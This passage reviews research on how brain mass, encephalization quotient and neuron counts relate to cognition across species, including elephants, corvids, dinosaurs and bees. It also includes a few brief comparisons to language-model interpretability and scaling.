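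Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B also uses ordinary addition for calendar questions. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal result of a month question into an addition problem, the model often answered with the sum from the month question. It did so in 63% of cases even when it had got the month question wrong. For twenty months after October, for example, it had reached 30 but failed to convert it to a month. A procedure that serves several kinds of question is closer to general reasoning than a separate set of rules for each. But the model could not do the same wrap-around calculations when Feucht and colleagues posed them explicitly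 as arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

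## Brain size, neuron counts and cognition across species

Researchers can't grow the same brain at different sizes, as they can with small neural networks. To study how size relates to cognition in animals, they give one test to many species and compare the scores with some measure of the brain. Most of them start from the scale argument, that a bigger system should have more cognition. This runs in the opposite direction to the storage argument. To test the scale argument, they first have to decide what counts as a bigger brain.

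### Brain mass and the encephalization quotient

Elephants have much heavier brains than humans. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the brain of an adult male African elephant weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human brain.

In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison popularized a correction for body size. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its size. Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, give Jerison's formula for the expected mass, which makes the quotient

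$$\text{EQ} = \frac{\text{brain mass}}{0.12 \times (\text{body mass})^{0.667}},$$

with both masses in grams. Doubling an animal's body mass raises its expected brain mass by about 59%. A person who weighs 70 kilograms has an expected brain mass of about 205 grams and an actual one of about 1,500, so their EQ is about 7.

Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, explain the reasoning behind this. A larger body takes more brain tissue to control, so any tissue beyond the expected amount should be free for more demanding work. (Capability density, a measure of language models, also divides an actual value by an expected one.)

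EQ became popular partly because it puts humans far ahead of every other species, but it seems to rank some of the other species badly. The African elephant's EQ is 1.3, about the same as a squirrel's or a camel's, which seems too low given how flexibly elephants behave. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, yet great apes do better than capuchins on cognitive tests. Absolute brain mass ranks gorillas above capuchins, which is consistent with those test results.

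Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that no single formula can give the expected brain mass for all mammals, because brain mass rises with body mass at a different rate in each group. If one line is fitted to insect-eating mammals together with monkeys and apes, the largest-brained monkeys and apes fall below it and the smallest-brained insect-eaters fall above it. Brain composition also differs between groups. Monkeys and apes have about twice as much neocortex (the outer layer of a mammal's brain) as carnivores with a medulla (the lowest part of the brainstem) of the same size, so two animals with the same encephalization quotient (EQ, the ratio of actual to expected brain mass) can have very different brains.

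### Neuron counts in elephants and bears

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators proposed counting neurons instead. They dissolve brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, stain the nuclei that came from neurons, and count the nuclei in samples under a microscope. The method gave the following figures for the elephant. The human cerebellum figure is the total minus the figures for the other regions.

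| Brain region | Neurons in the African elephant | Neurons in a human |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Cerebellum | 250.7 billion | about 69 billion |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |

The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has about a third as many neurons. Nearly all the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for controlling movement. An elephant has about 45 neurons there for each one in the cortex, while other mammals average about four. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

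"The Elephant Brain in Numbers" concludes that the number of neurons in the cortex explains why humans outperform elephants. However, the same research group had earlier proposed that cognition depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and an elephant has three times as many of those as a human. The elephant count therefore helped the group decide which neurons matter, so it supports the revised hypothesis less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

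Counting neurons also treats them all as equal. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate that neurons in the elephant's cortex, including their branches, are 10 to 40 times larger than those in other mammals. If larger neurons have more synapses, where learning takes place, a neuron count understates how much an elephant's cortex can store.

Carnivores show how much the choice of measure matters. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) counted neurons in one or two animals from each of eight species. The table gives five of these species, with EQs calculated from the reported masses using Jerison's formula.

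| Species | Brain mass (grams) | EQ | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 34 | 0.84 | 438 million |
| Cat | 35 | 1.06 | 250 million |
| Dog | 86 | 0.98 | 528 million |
| Lion | 199 | 0.52 | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 315 | 0.53 | 251 million |

The bear has the heaviest brain, the cat the highest EQ, and the lion the most cortical neurons, slightly more than the dog. The bear's brain is nine times as heavy as the cat's, but its cortex has about the same number of neurons. That neuron count comes from a single zoo bear whose cortex was unusually thin for its surface area. This bear may have lost cortical tissue, so others could have more neurons.

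### Tests across many species

Deaner and colleagues (2007) combined the results of many earlier experiments on primates into an estimate of general cognitive ability. Absolute brain size predicted this estimate best, while encephalization quotient (EQ) predicted it poorly. Measures based on the neocortex did no better than measures of the whole brain.

In 2014, a team led by Evan MacLean tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks, which the psychologist Michael Beran describes in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches an experimenter move it somewhere else. The animal makes an error if it searches the old place. In the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and an animal that reaches straight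 for the visible food hits the tube's wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of the species' scores and explained considerably more of the variation than brain volume corrected for body mass.

Beran doubts that these results reveal much about the evolution of self-control. Researchers usually define self-control as giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and neither task offers that choice. The tasks also make opposite demands on habit, since an animal has to abandon a habit in the A-not-B task but could pass the cylinder task by repeating the movement it had learned with the opaque tube.

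A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, found that only anthropoids (monkeys and apes) scored significantly above chance on the A-not-B task. It also notes that in MacLean's results, brain size predicted scores among anthropoids (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). So there is little evidence that brain size predicts scores across mammals in general. However, the A-not-B data covered only three bird species and six non-anthropoid primate species, so these groups' failure to beat chance is weak evidence that they lack the ability.

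Relative brain size was a better predictor in carnivores. Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016), in *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores*, gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a closed box with food inside. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to open it. Bears did best, even though the bear that Jardim-Messeder and colleagues examined had a low EQ and a low neuron count. Bears' strong paws and habit of tearing things open for food may also have helped them open the box.

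Van Schaik and colleagues examined short-term memory using data from ManyPrimates, a collaboration that had tested 421 animals from 41 primate species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup 0, 15 or 30 seconds later. ManyPrimates had found no link between scores and any of 11 aspects of a species' way of life, such as its diet or the size of its groups.

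Brain mass did predict the scores. In the full sample, the relation was borderline (p = 0.042) and lost significance after a correction for testing more than one measure. But some species had only one or two animals, whose scores said little about the species. Among the 11 species with at least ten animals each, the relation was very strong (p < 0.001). The fitted line for these species is

$$\text{share correct} \approx 0.137 + 0.114 \ln(\text{brain mass in grams}).$$

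This gives about 40% correct choices for a species with a 10-gram brain, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing, and about 66% for a species with a 100-gram brain. EQ did not significantly predict performance in either sample (p = 0.45 and p = 0.50).

But the relation may have little to do with memory. Small-brained species did worse even with no delay, and every group's scores fell at about the same rate as the delay grew. If larger brains remember better, all species should have done well with no delay, and small-brained species should have fallen behind as it grew. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that the test partly measured attention. They cite an earlier experiment in which monkeys remembered the location of food much better with nine boxes than with two, apparently because they didn't bother to watch closely when the task was easy. Small-brained species may also have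 taken longer to choose, which would have made their real delays longer.

Lemurs provide evidence against a simple relation between brain size and cognition. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested whether six species would steal food from a person who could not see it. When one of two people had their back turned, the lemurs chose that person 67.5% of the time on average. They performed at chance when the only difference was whether a headband covered the person's eyes or mouth. Species that live in larger groups did better, but brain size did not predict scores on this task or on a test of inhibitory control. With six species, the study could have detected only a strong relation with brain size. The link with group size also depended partly on the ring-tailed lemur, which has the largest groups and scored highest.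 Without that species, the link remained significant only when the person's back was turned.

The mouse lemur, whose brain is about 200 times smaller than a chimpanzee's, is a more extreme case. In *The lemur baseline* (2020), Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler gave mouse lemurs and two larger lemur species a battery of tests previously used with monkeys and apes. The tests covered physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden food, and social ones, such as following a person's gaze. The three lemur species did about equally well despite their very different brain sizes. As a group, they did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tests but matched them on the social ones. Because the battery covered many kinds of problem, these results are better evidence about general ability than a score on one task.

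### Birds and the change from grams to neurons

Results from birds challenged the relation between scores and absolute brain mass more directly, since the largest bird brains weigh only a few tens of grams. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three species of corvids (the crow family), and they did as well as great apes. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that absolute brain size still predicted scores among birds. The relation failed only in comparisons between birds and primates.

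Neuron counts offered a way to save it. In the same year, Olkowicz and colleagues studied the brains of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds, which include corvids, had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Most of the extra neurons were in the forebrain, so large parrots and corvids have at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues use these numbers to explain why corvids do so well.

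Corvids get the same score as apes with less brain. Researchers concluded that brain mass was the wrong measure of size and that corvid brains, counted in neurons, were not as small as they looked. Someone who infers generality from small size might instead have concluded that corvids use a more general procedure than apes. Counting neurons is reasonable, since they have a clearer role in cognition than brain mass does. But the change makes the relation between size and cognition harder to refute, because researchers can change the unit whenever a small brain does well.

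Using neuron counts instead of brain size also explains only part of corvids' performance. By neuron count, corvids are comparable to monkeys, but they had matched great apes, which have more cortical neurons than those monkeys. The rest may be due to an easy test, since species that score near the maximum can't be ranked by ability.

Other birds fit the neuron account less well. According to *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, parrots, corvids and great apes will all wait unusually long for a better reward. Yet parrots did worse than corvids and apes on the cylinder task, even though they have plenty of forebrain neurons. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a songbird much smaller than a raven did well on the same task. Either neuron numbers matter less than the corvid results suggest, or the task is a poor measure of self-control.

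Evidence from outside the cylinder task is more consistent. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* compared songbird species on several problems in captivity. Species with larger brains, both in absolute terms and relative to body size, did better. So did species that ornithologists had more often seen inventing new ways of getting food in the wild. Species known for trying new kinds of food did no better than others, which makes it less likely that boldness or less fussy eating explains the results.

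### *Tyrannosaurus*

If neuron counts determine cognition, researchers should also be able to use them to infer something about the cognition of extinct animals. In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had over 3 billion neurons in its forebrain, about as many as a baboon, and concluded that it had "macaque- or baboon-like cognition".

A cast of the inside of a fossil skull gives the volume of the space that held the brain. To get a neuron count from this volume, a researcher estimates how much of the space the brain filled, how much of the brain was forebrain, and how densely its neurons were packed. The researcher then compares the count with those of living animals, assuming that animals with similar counts have similar abilities.

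Errors in these estimates multiply. For example, a hypothetical estimate of 3 billion neurons might assume that the brain filled the whole braincase and had neurons as densely packed as a bird's. If the brain filled only half the braincase and its neurons were a fifth as dense, the true count would be 300 million.

Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2024), in *How smart was T. rex?*, repeated Herculano-Houzel's analysis with more data and got much lower neuron counts for large meat-eating dinosaurs. The difference was partly statistical. As *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* explains, Herculano-Houzel had fitted an ordinary regression line, which treats every species as independent, while Caspar and colleagues used a method that allows for shared ancestry. They also argued that even accurate neuron counts are a flawed guide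 to cognition.

Jensen and colleagues then criticized Caspar's team, though they agreed that nobody can reliably count a dinosaur's neurons. They defended forebrain neuron counts as the best brain-based guide to cognition in living birds and mammals. They also cited the hypothesis that warm-blooded animals evolved larger brains with denser neurons because they need a lot of food and must search for it efficiently. A warm-blooded *Tyrannosaurus* would then be a poor match for living reptiles, and they concluded that its cognition was "*T. rex*-like".

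Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) replied in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that the fossils do not support this hypothesis. Many extinct groups that were probably warm-blooded show no marked increase in brain size. Some relatives of *Tyrannosaurus* kept small, simply shaped brains for about 150 million years.

Their most important argument is that bigger animals have more neurons whether or not they are more intelligent. Body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals and 90% across primates. It accounts for 60% across birds and 88% among parrots and songbirds. Even humans and ravens have about as many neurons as expected for their group and body size. A high count in an animal as large as *Tyrannosaurus* would therefore need no special explanation.

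The reply also withdrew the 2024 argument by Caspar's team that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but no greater cognitive ability. A new count from a minke whale suggests that earlier estimates for whales were far too high.

By the end of 2025, Caspar's team and Jensen's team agreed that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are too vague to support conclusions about cognition, but they still disagreed about living animals. Jensen's team had cited 16 papers as evidence that neuron counts predict cognition. Caspar's team points out that none of these papers used neuron counts directly, and knows of only one study that combined measured counts with statistics that account for shared ancestry. That study found that birds with more neurons more often invent new ways of feeding.

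### What comparisons between species can show

The link between neurons and body mass is also a problem for studies of living species. Larger primate species tend to have more neurons, but they may also have a longer reach, stronger hands or less fear of the experimenter, any of which could raise their scores. Correcting for body mass does not solve the problem, because it also removes any real effect of the neurons that large animals have. Absolute brain size predicts primates' scores better than EQ does, but this could be because neurons matter or because large bodies bring some other advantage.

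Related species can also share traits because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and do well on many tests, but they may have inherited both traits from one ancestral ape. Counting them as three independent cases would exaggerate the evidence. The main recent studies use statistical methods that account for shared ancestry, but these methods cannot add independent cases. Van Schaik and colleagues' strongest result is based on 11 species.

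Comparisons within a species avoid many of these problems, since the animals have similar bodies and ways of life. The results are mixed. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a study in which dog breeds with larger brains were better at holding back an action. Caspar and colleagues report no effect of neuron number in laboratory mice and a moderate one in humans that differs between the sexes, though the human studies estimated neuron numbers indirectly. (Guppies bred for larger brains do show an effect.)

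Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, make the more basic objection that there is no general cognitive capacity, separate from an animal's senses and movements, that species have more or less of. The usual comparisons assume that there is. Barton and Barrett compare the search for the best measure of it to an argument over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders better captures how engines work.

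Barton and Barrett see no clear place to draw a line between seeing and thinking, and some of their evidence comes from the brain. Vision involves much more of a primate's cortex than the areas usually labelled visual. Regions further along the visual pathway also help with attention, working memory and judging numbers, and they are where humans and macaques differ most. The macaque's primary visual area, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is about half the size of the human one, while the visual areas beyond it are 14% as large as their human counterparts.

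They also describe experiments in which the body affected the result of a supposedly cognitive test. Human babies who fail the A-not-B task can pass it if an experimenter attaches weights to their arms or stands them up at the right moment. In another study, monkeys watched a person perform sleight of hand with food, and how a species responded depended on whether its own thumbs could make the movement. Because the body can affect test results, it is hard to attribute a difference between two species with different limbs to their brains alone.

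These examples show that bodies influence scores, but species could still have general abilities in common. Such abilities would explain why species that do well on one kind of test often do well on others. Van Schaik and colleagues interpret their results this way because total brain size predicted scores about as well as the brain regions most closely linked to memory did. However, they had data on some of those regions for only a few species.

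Barton and Barrett's objection is strongest when the species are very different. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which continue to explore in complex ways even after amputation. An experimenter may learn little about how an octopus solves problems from a test designed for an animal with hands and a central brain. This is much less of a problem when comparing ravens with jackdaws, because the two species have similar bodies and use them in similar ways.

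## Experiments on animals with small brains

A honeybee's brain weighs about one milligram, far less than any bird's, yet bees can learn to sort images into categories and keep track of small numbers of objects. In *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven used such abilities to argue that brain size has less to do with cognition than most people assume.

Chittka and Niven thought that large animals have large brains partly because bigger muscles need more and larger neurons to control them. Much of the remaining tissue repeats circuits that smaller brains already have. The repetition can sharpen vision, allow more parallel processing and enlarge memory, but they doubted that it leads to new kinds of behaviour. In *Bigger not necessarily better, when it comes to brains* (2009), a press release about the paper, Chittka said that larger brains might often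 be "bigger hard drives, not necessarily better processors".

A bee may lack storage more than it lacks procedures, so its successes seem more likely to come from general rules than from memory. But Chittka and Niven pointed to simulations in which very small networks could judge numbers or sort things into categories. If counting needs few neurons, an animal that counts may have nothing more general than a counting circuit.

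### Counting in bees

*Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers came to believe that bees can count. In the 1990s, Chittka and Karl Geiger trained honeybees to fly 262.5 metres to a feeder between the third and fourth of a row of large yellow tents. They then moved the tents closer together, so that the usual distance took the bees past four tents, and put a second feeder between the third and fourth. About three quarters of the bees flew the usual distance, but the rest stopped after three tents. Chittka and Geiger called this "proto-counting" because they had not tested whether the bees could count anything else.

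Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan later trained bees to find food after a set number of stripes in a tunnel. They changed the spacing every five minutes so that the bees couldn't rely on distance. The bees managed up to four stripes, and still searched in the right place when discs or barriers replaced the stripes. In another experiment, bees saw two or three dots at the entrance to a maze and learned to choose the arm marked with the same number. They could do this with new shapes, colours and arrangements, but not when the entrance showed four.

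In 2018, a year before their arithmetic experiment, Howard and colleagues made the stronger claim that bees have concepts of "less than", "greater than" and zero. They had trained bees to choose whichever display had fewer shapes, and when they then offered a blank display, the bees tended to prefer it.

### The four-neuron model

Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, showed how little machinery such results might require. They simulated what a bee sees as it flies one or two centimetres in front of a display. At that distance, the model's field of view covers a patch only about one or two centimetres wide, so flying across the display turns a still picture into a sequence of light and dark. Four simulated neurons process this sequence:

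1. The brightness neuron responds whenever the light in the patch changes, as when the bee passes from white paper to a black shape.
2. The brightness memory neuron receives a strong signal from the brightness neuron and feeds back on itself. Any change drives it close to its maximum, and its activity then fades.
3. The counting memory neuron also feeds back on itself but receives only a weak signal. Each change raises its activity a little, so its activity reflects how many changes have occurred.
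4. The evaluation neuron subtracts the counting memory from the brightness memory, so its activity falls as the bee passes more shapes.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the brightness memory is 1 after any change, and each change adds 0.05 to the counting memory. Each shape causes two changes, one when the bee reaches it and one when the bee leaves it. The evaluation is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 after two shapes and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 after four. A bee that leaves whenever the evaluation drops below 0.7 will land on displays with two shapes and reject those with four. If the rule is reversed, the bee chooses the larger number.

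Vasas and Chittka ran the model on the recorded flight path of a bee trained to choose two items over four, and it correctly predicted where the bee landed and which displays it rejected. Howard and colleagues had not recorded flight paths, so for their experiment the model followed an ideal route that crossed each shape once. It reproduced the bees' preference for the blank display and made fewer mistakes when the numbers were further apart, as the bees did. It also chose zero over two, which the bees had failed to do. The model does not represent "less", "more" or "zero" as concepts.

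The model shows that a small circuit could produce these results, but not that bees use it. Vasas and Chittka set the connection strengths by hand and did not explain how a bee would learn them. The four neurons also don't include the systems that steer the bee and remember which shapes it has visited, so four understates the size of the whole system, much as Limite's training compute leaves out the compute used for its teacher.

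Rapp, Nawrot and Stern (2020), in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, trained one simulated neuron to count how often the digit 1 appeared in an image. It was right 48% of the time, compared with 41% for a conventional image-recognition network that had trained for much longer. But the two were almost the same size when measured by the number of values that learning could adjust, since the neuron had 10,000 adjustable synapses and the network had 11,079 parameters.

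### How bees inspect a display

The four-neuron model depends on bees looking at shapes one at a time. MaBouDi, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, tested this by filming 40 bumblebees. They trained four groups of ten to choose one shape over three, three over one, two over four or four over two. They then tracked each bee's position for two minutes in front of displays that offered no reward.

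The bees hovered longer in front of displays with more shapes, whether they then landed or left. People can see at a glance that a picture contains three objects, but the bees apparently had to inspect at least some of the shapes in turn. They returned to an already inspected shape less than 1% of the time, so they must have kept track of where they had been.

However, the bees did not follow the model's ideal route. On average, they accepted a four-shape display after inspecting only about 2.5 shapes. The researchers may have missed quick glances, because they counted an inspection only if the bee stayed in front of a shape for more than 0.2 seconds. The bees may also have taken in two shapes at once, or stopped when they had seen enough, since reaching a third shape is enough to tell a four-shape display from a two-shape one.

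A 2021 experiment suggests that some bees do not use number. MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 honeybees to choose displays with either more or fewer shapes, using the displays from Howard and colleagues' 2018 experiment. Every display had the same total black area, but those with more shapes usually also had a greater total edge length and finer alternation of light and dark. When the displays contained a new shape, the bees chose correctly 71% of the time.

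The researchers then offered displays of two and three shapes in which the two-shape display had longer edges and finer alternation. Bees trained to choose "more" preferred two shapes, and bees trained to choose "fewer" preferred three. Overall, about 63% of choices followed the visual cues rather than the number. This result is much stronger evidence than the nine-neuron network the same researchers built, because it shows what real bees did when the two explanations predicted different choices.

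### One mechanism or many tricks

The small size of a bee's brain could support two opposite conclusions. The bee may have no room for separate machinery for each task and have to reuse a few flexible mechanisms, or its brain may be too small for anything flexible, so that it must solve each task with a simple trick.

There is some evidence that insect brains reuse circuits for different tasks. Bees estimate how far they have flown by adding up the motion of the scene past their eyes, and Vasas and Chittka suggest that the same circuit might add up shapes. In *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, Waddell and Park (2025) propose that insects and humans share several basic operations, including taking longer over harder decisions and applying what they have learned in new settings. Fruit flies, for example, can recognize a visual pattern that has moved or appears against a new background.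 Waddell and Park argue that human cognition may have grown out of operations like these.

There is also evidence of tricks. In one experiment, bees learned to tell whether an object was above or below a reference shape, which seemed to require a concept of spatial relations. High-speed video suggested that they could have solved the task by looking only at the bottom of each picture. If the reference shape was there, the other object had to be above it. Bumblebees visiting wild flowers with five nectaries almost never probe a sixth time, but needed over 1,000 trials in a laboratory to learn to leave an artificial flower after two or three probes. If they used a general ability to count to five in the field, they should have been able to apply it to two more easily. (The laboratory task may also have required them to learn a new sequence of movements.)

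Brain size alone does not show whether a bee relies on separate tricks or a flexible mechanism. Vasas and Chittka allow that a real counting circuit might need tens of neurons to cope with noise. At 50 neurons per trick, a thousand tricks would take 50,000 neurons, or about 6% of the 810,000 in a worker bee's brain. A bee therefore has plenty of room for separate tricks, just as a billion-parameter language model has plenty of room for an exam's answer key. The bee also has room for a flexible mechanism, if such a mechanism can be small.

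### Morgan's canon

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for choosing between such explanations in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Morgan's canon is that one should not attribute an animal's behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony discover the trick by accident while looking out through the railings, and improve only gradually. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches. For bees, the canon favours a response to edges or changes in brightness over a concept of number.

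One objection is that it is often unclear which process is lower. Skorupski and colleagues point out that researchers demand elaborate controls to show that an animal is using number instead of a continuous quantity such as area. This demand assumes that number is harder to process, but the small size of counting circuits suggests otherwise. Counting may seem advanced only because people associate it with mathematics.

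The canon also guards only against crediting an animal with a mental ability it lacks. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that wrongly denying an animal an ability is equally an error. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the habit of denying animals humanlike traits "anthropodenial". Simplicity does not justify the canon, since a theory with ten separate tricks may be more complicated than a theory with one mechanism that handles ten tasks.

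Another philosopher, Simon Fitzpatrick, argued in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008) that researchers should accept whichever explanation the evidence supports and suspend judgement when it supports neither. Morgan came close to this view in a later edition of his book, where he allowed an appeal to a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the canon sets low prior odds for the higher process but gives no reason to ignore a result that the lower process makes improbable.

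### Tests of transfer

Researchers often test for concepts by changing the shapes or numbers after training. In the 2020 study, all four groups of bumblebees coped with new shapes and sizes, and three of the four coped with a new colour. Success on such tests rules out reliance on stored pictures, but MaBouDi and colleagues' nine-neuron network also passes them, because the new shapes alternate between light and dark just as the old ones did.

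Tests with new numbers also leave the question open. The network can apply "choose more" to numbers outside its training range because the alternation keeps increasing with the number of shapes. The bumblebees gave mixed results. Those trained to choose three over one then chose four over two, as if following a rule to pick the larger number. But those trained to choose two over four showed no preference between one and three. They may have been looking for the number closest to two, which would make one and three equally good.

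The four-neuron model scores each display separately and can learn to accept high or low scores. Vasas and Chittka therefore expect that bees that work the same way could not learn to choose the middle of three numbers. If bees did learn this, it would be evidence against the model, but it would not prove that they used number.

Transfer from number to another quantity is better evidence of a shared mechanism. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* describes experiments in which bees learned to choose larger or smaller numbers, then saw equal numbers of shapes in different sizes. The bees matched "more" with larger shapes and "less" with smaller ones. This suggests that they have a sense of magnitude that covers both number and size. Such a sense would be more general than a counting trick, but the result also weakens the claim that bees have a separate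 concept of number.

The same paper reports that bees trained on one number preferred the left side when both sides showed a smaller number, and the right side when both showed a larger one. The two displays were identical, so no visual difference between them could have guided the choice. But the bees could have compared the new display with the one they remembered by some quantity other than number, unless the training displays ruled this out.

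Transfer between senses is harder to explain by visual cues. MaBouDi and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys added up a mixed series of shapes and tones and matched the total to a picture with the same number of squares. Edge length cannot explain this, because tones have no edges. Bumblebees have shown transfer between senses with objects, though not with number. In 2020, Cwyn Solvi and colleagues trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by sight alone, and the bees could then tell them apart by touch in the dark. Bees trained by touch could also tell the shapes apart by sight.

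An animal given a task without training has no chance to learn a trick from the experimenter. In 2026, Finnish researchers reported that buff-tailed bumblebees rolled a ball under an artificial flower that was out of reach and climbed on it to drink. Garcia de Jesús (2026), in *Bumblebees can solve problems on their own*, compares the ball to a ladder. Kovac (2026), in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, adds that the bees' strategies included cheating. The result is evidence against a trained association, but bumblebees also roll balls without a reward. Their movements would count as planning only if they were more directed towards the flower than in ordinary rolling.

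A single animal can also switch between a general rule and a shortcut. MaBouDi and colleagues describe bumblebees that had to choose shapes by relative size. Midway through training, the bees switched to repeating a choice after a reward and changing it after a failure. A high score at the end of training would have hidden the switch.

### Brain size within a group

To see whether a larger brain helps an animal solve problems, biologists at Stockholm University bred guppies for brain size relative to body size, creating three large-brained and three small-brained lines. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, examined 53 females after five generations. A female guppy has about 4.3 million neurons, four or five times as many as a honeybee. The large-brained females' brains were about 15.4% heavier and had about 11.9% more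 neurons than those of the small-brained females.

In earlier tests, the large-brained lines did better than the small-brained lines at learning about numbers, finding their way through a maze, telling potential mates apart, avoiding predators and adjusting when the rewarded choice changed. The two sets of lines had equally sharp sight and the same proportions of main brain regions. An advantage in so many kinds of task suggests that a larger brain has a general benefit.

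The experiment compares fish of the same species, which avoids most differences in body and way of life, although the large-brained females in the 2019 sample were slightly heavier. Breeding might also have changed other traits, such as boldness or motivation, that could affect every test. The tests are not fully independent evidence because they all used fish from the same few lines.

*Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* (Collado, Montaner and colleagues, 2021) compared 120 wild bees from 16 species. Each bee chose between a yellow and a blue strip, one dipped in sugar water and the other in plain water. After seven rounds of training, the researchers offered both colours without sugar. The bees had an estimated 64% chance of choosing the trained colour, compared with 50% for guessing.

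Bees with heavier brains learned better. Over all eight rounds, each extra milligram of brain added about half a correct choice, or 6 percentage points per round. The model's estimate for the final test is much larger. It implies that each extra milligram multiplied the odds of passing by about 24 (with an interval from about 2 to nearly 500), which would turn an even chance into a 96% chance. The final test involved only one choice per bee, so the estimate from all eight rounds is probably the better guide.

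For brain size relative to body size, the intervals for both measures included zero, so there is only weak evidence for Collado and colleagues' conclusion that relatively larger brains improve learning. They also left out 45 bees from three other groups that had ignored the strips or failed to complete the procedure. These included carpenter bees, which are among the largest bees. Motivation can clearly affect results on this test, and learning which colour is rewarded requires only a simple association. The study therefore supports a link between brain size and one kind of learning, but does not show whether larger-brained bees reason more generally.

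### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador proposed a different limit on size in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, so their genes must specify much of the necessary wiring. But a human genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain, so it must encode rules for building circuits, such as which types of neuron connect to each other. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it favours wiring that can adapt to many tasks.

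DNA has four letters, so a genome stores two bits per letter. A human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. Recording where one synapse leads in a brain of 100 billion neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a brain with 1,000 synapses per neuron would need about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. By the same calculation, the much smaller brains of some animals would need far fewer bits.

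| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Bits to list the connections | Bits in the genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 7,000 | 58,000 | 200 million |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | 50 million | 850 million | 360 million |
| Human | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 3.7 million billion | 6 billion |

The human genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold a full list of the brain's wiring. The fly's is only 2.4 times too small, and the worm's could hold its full list more than 3,000 times over. The real limits are tighter because only part of a genome concerns the brain, but the pressure to use compact wiring rules still grows with brain size. If such rules make an animal more general, this is a reason to expect more generality from large brains than from small ones.

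*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between compression and generality. It used a small artificial network as a "genome" that generated the parameters of a much larger one. Even when the genome was orders of magnitude smaller, the larger network could perform almost as well before training as a fully trained one. Compression also helped the network learn new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones.

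These results show that a bottleneck can favour reusable structure, but compact wiring rules can also build narrow circuits. A spider's genes produce a brain that can control web-spinning, a complex skill with one main use. A fly's optic lobe contains hundreds of nearly identical columns, each handling a small part of the scene, and a short rule can build one column and repeat it. Chittka and Niven described this repetition, which adds visual detail without adding new procedures.

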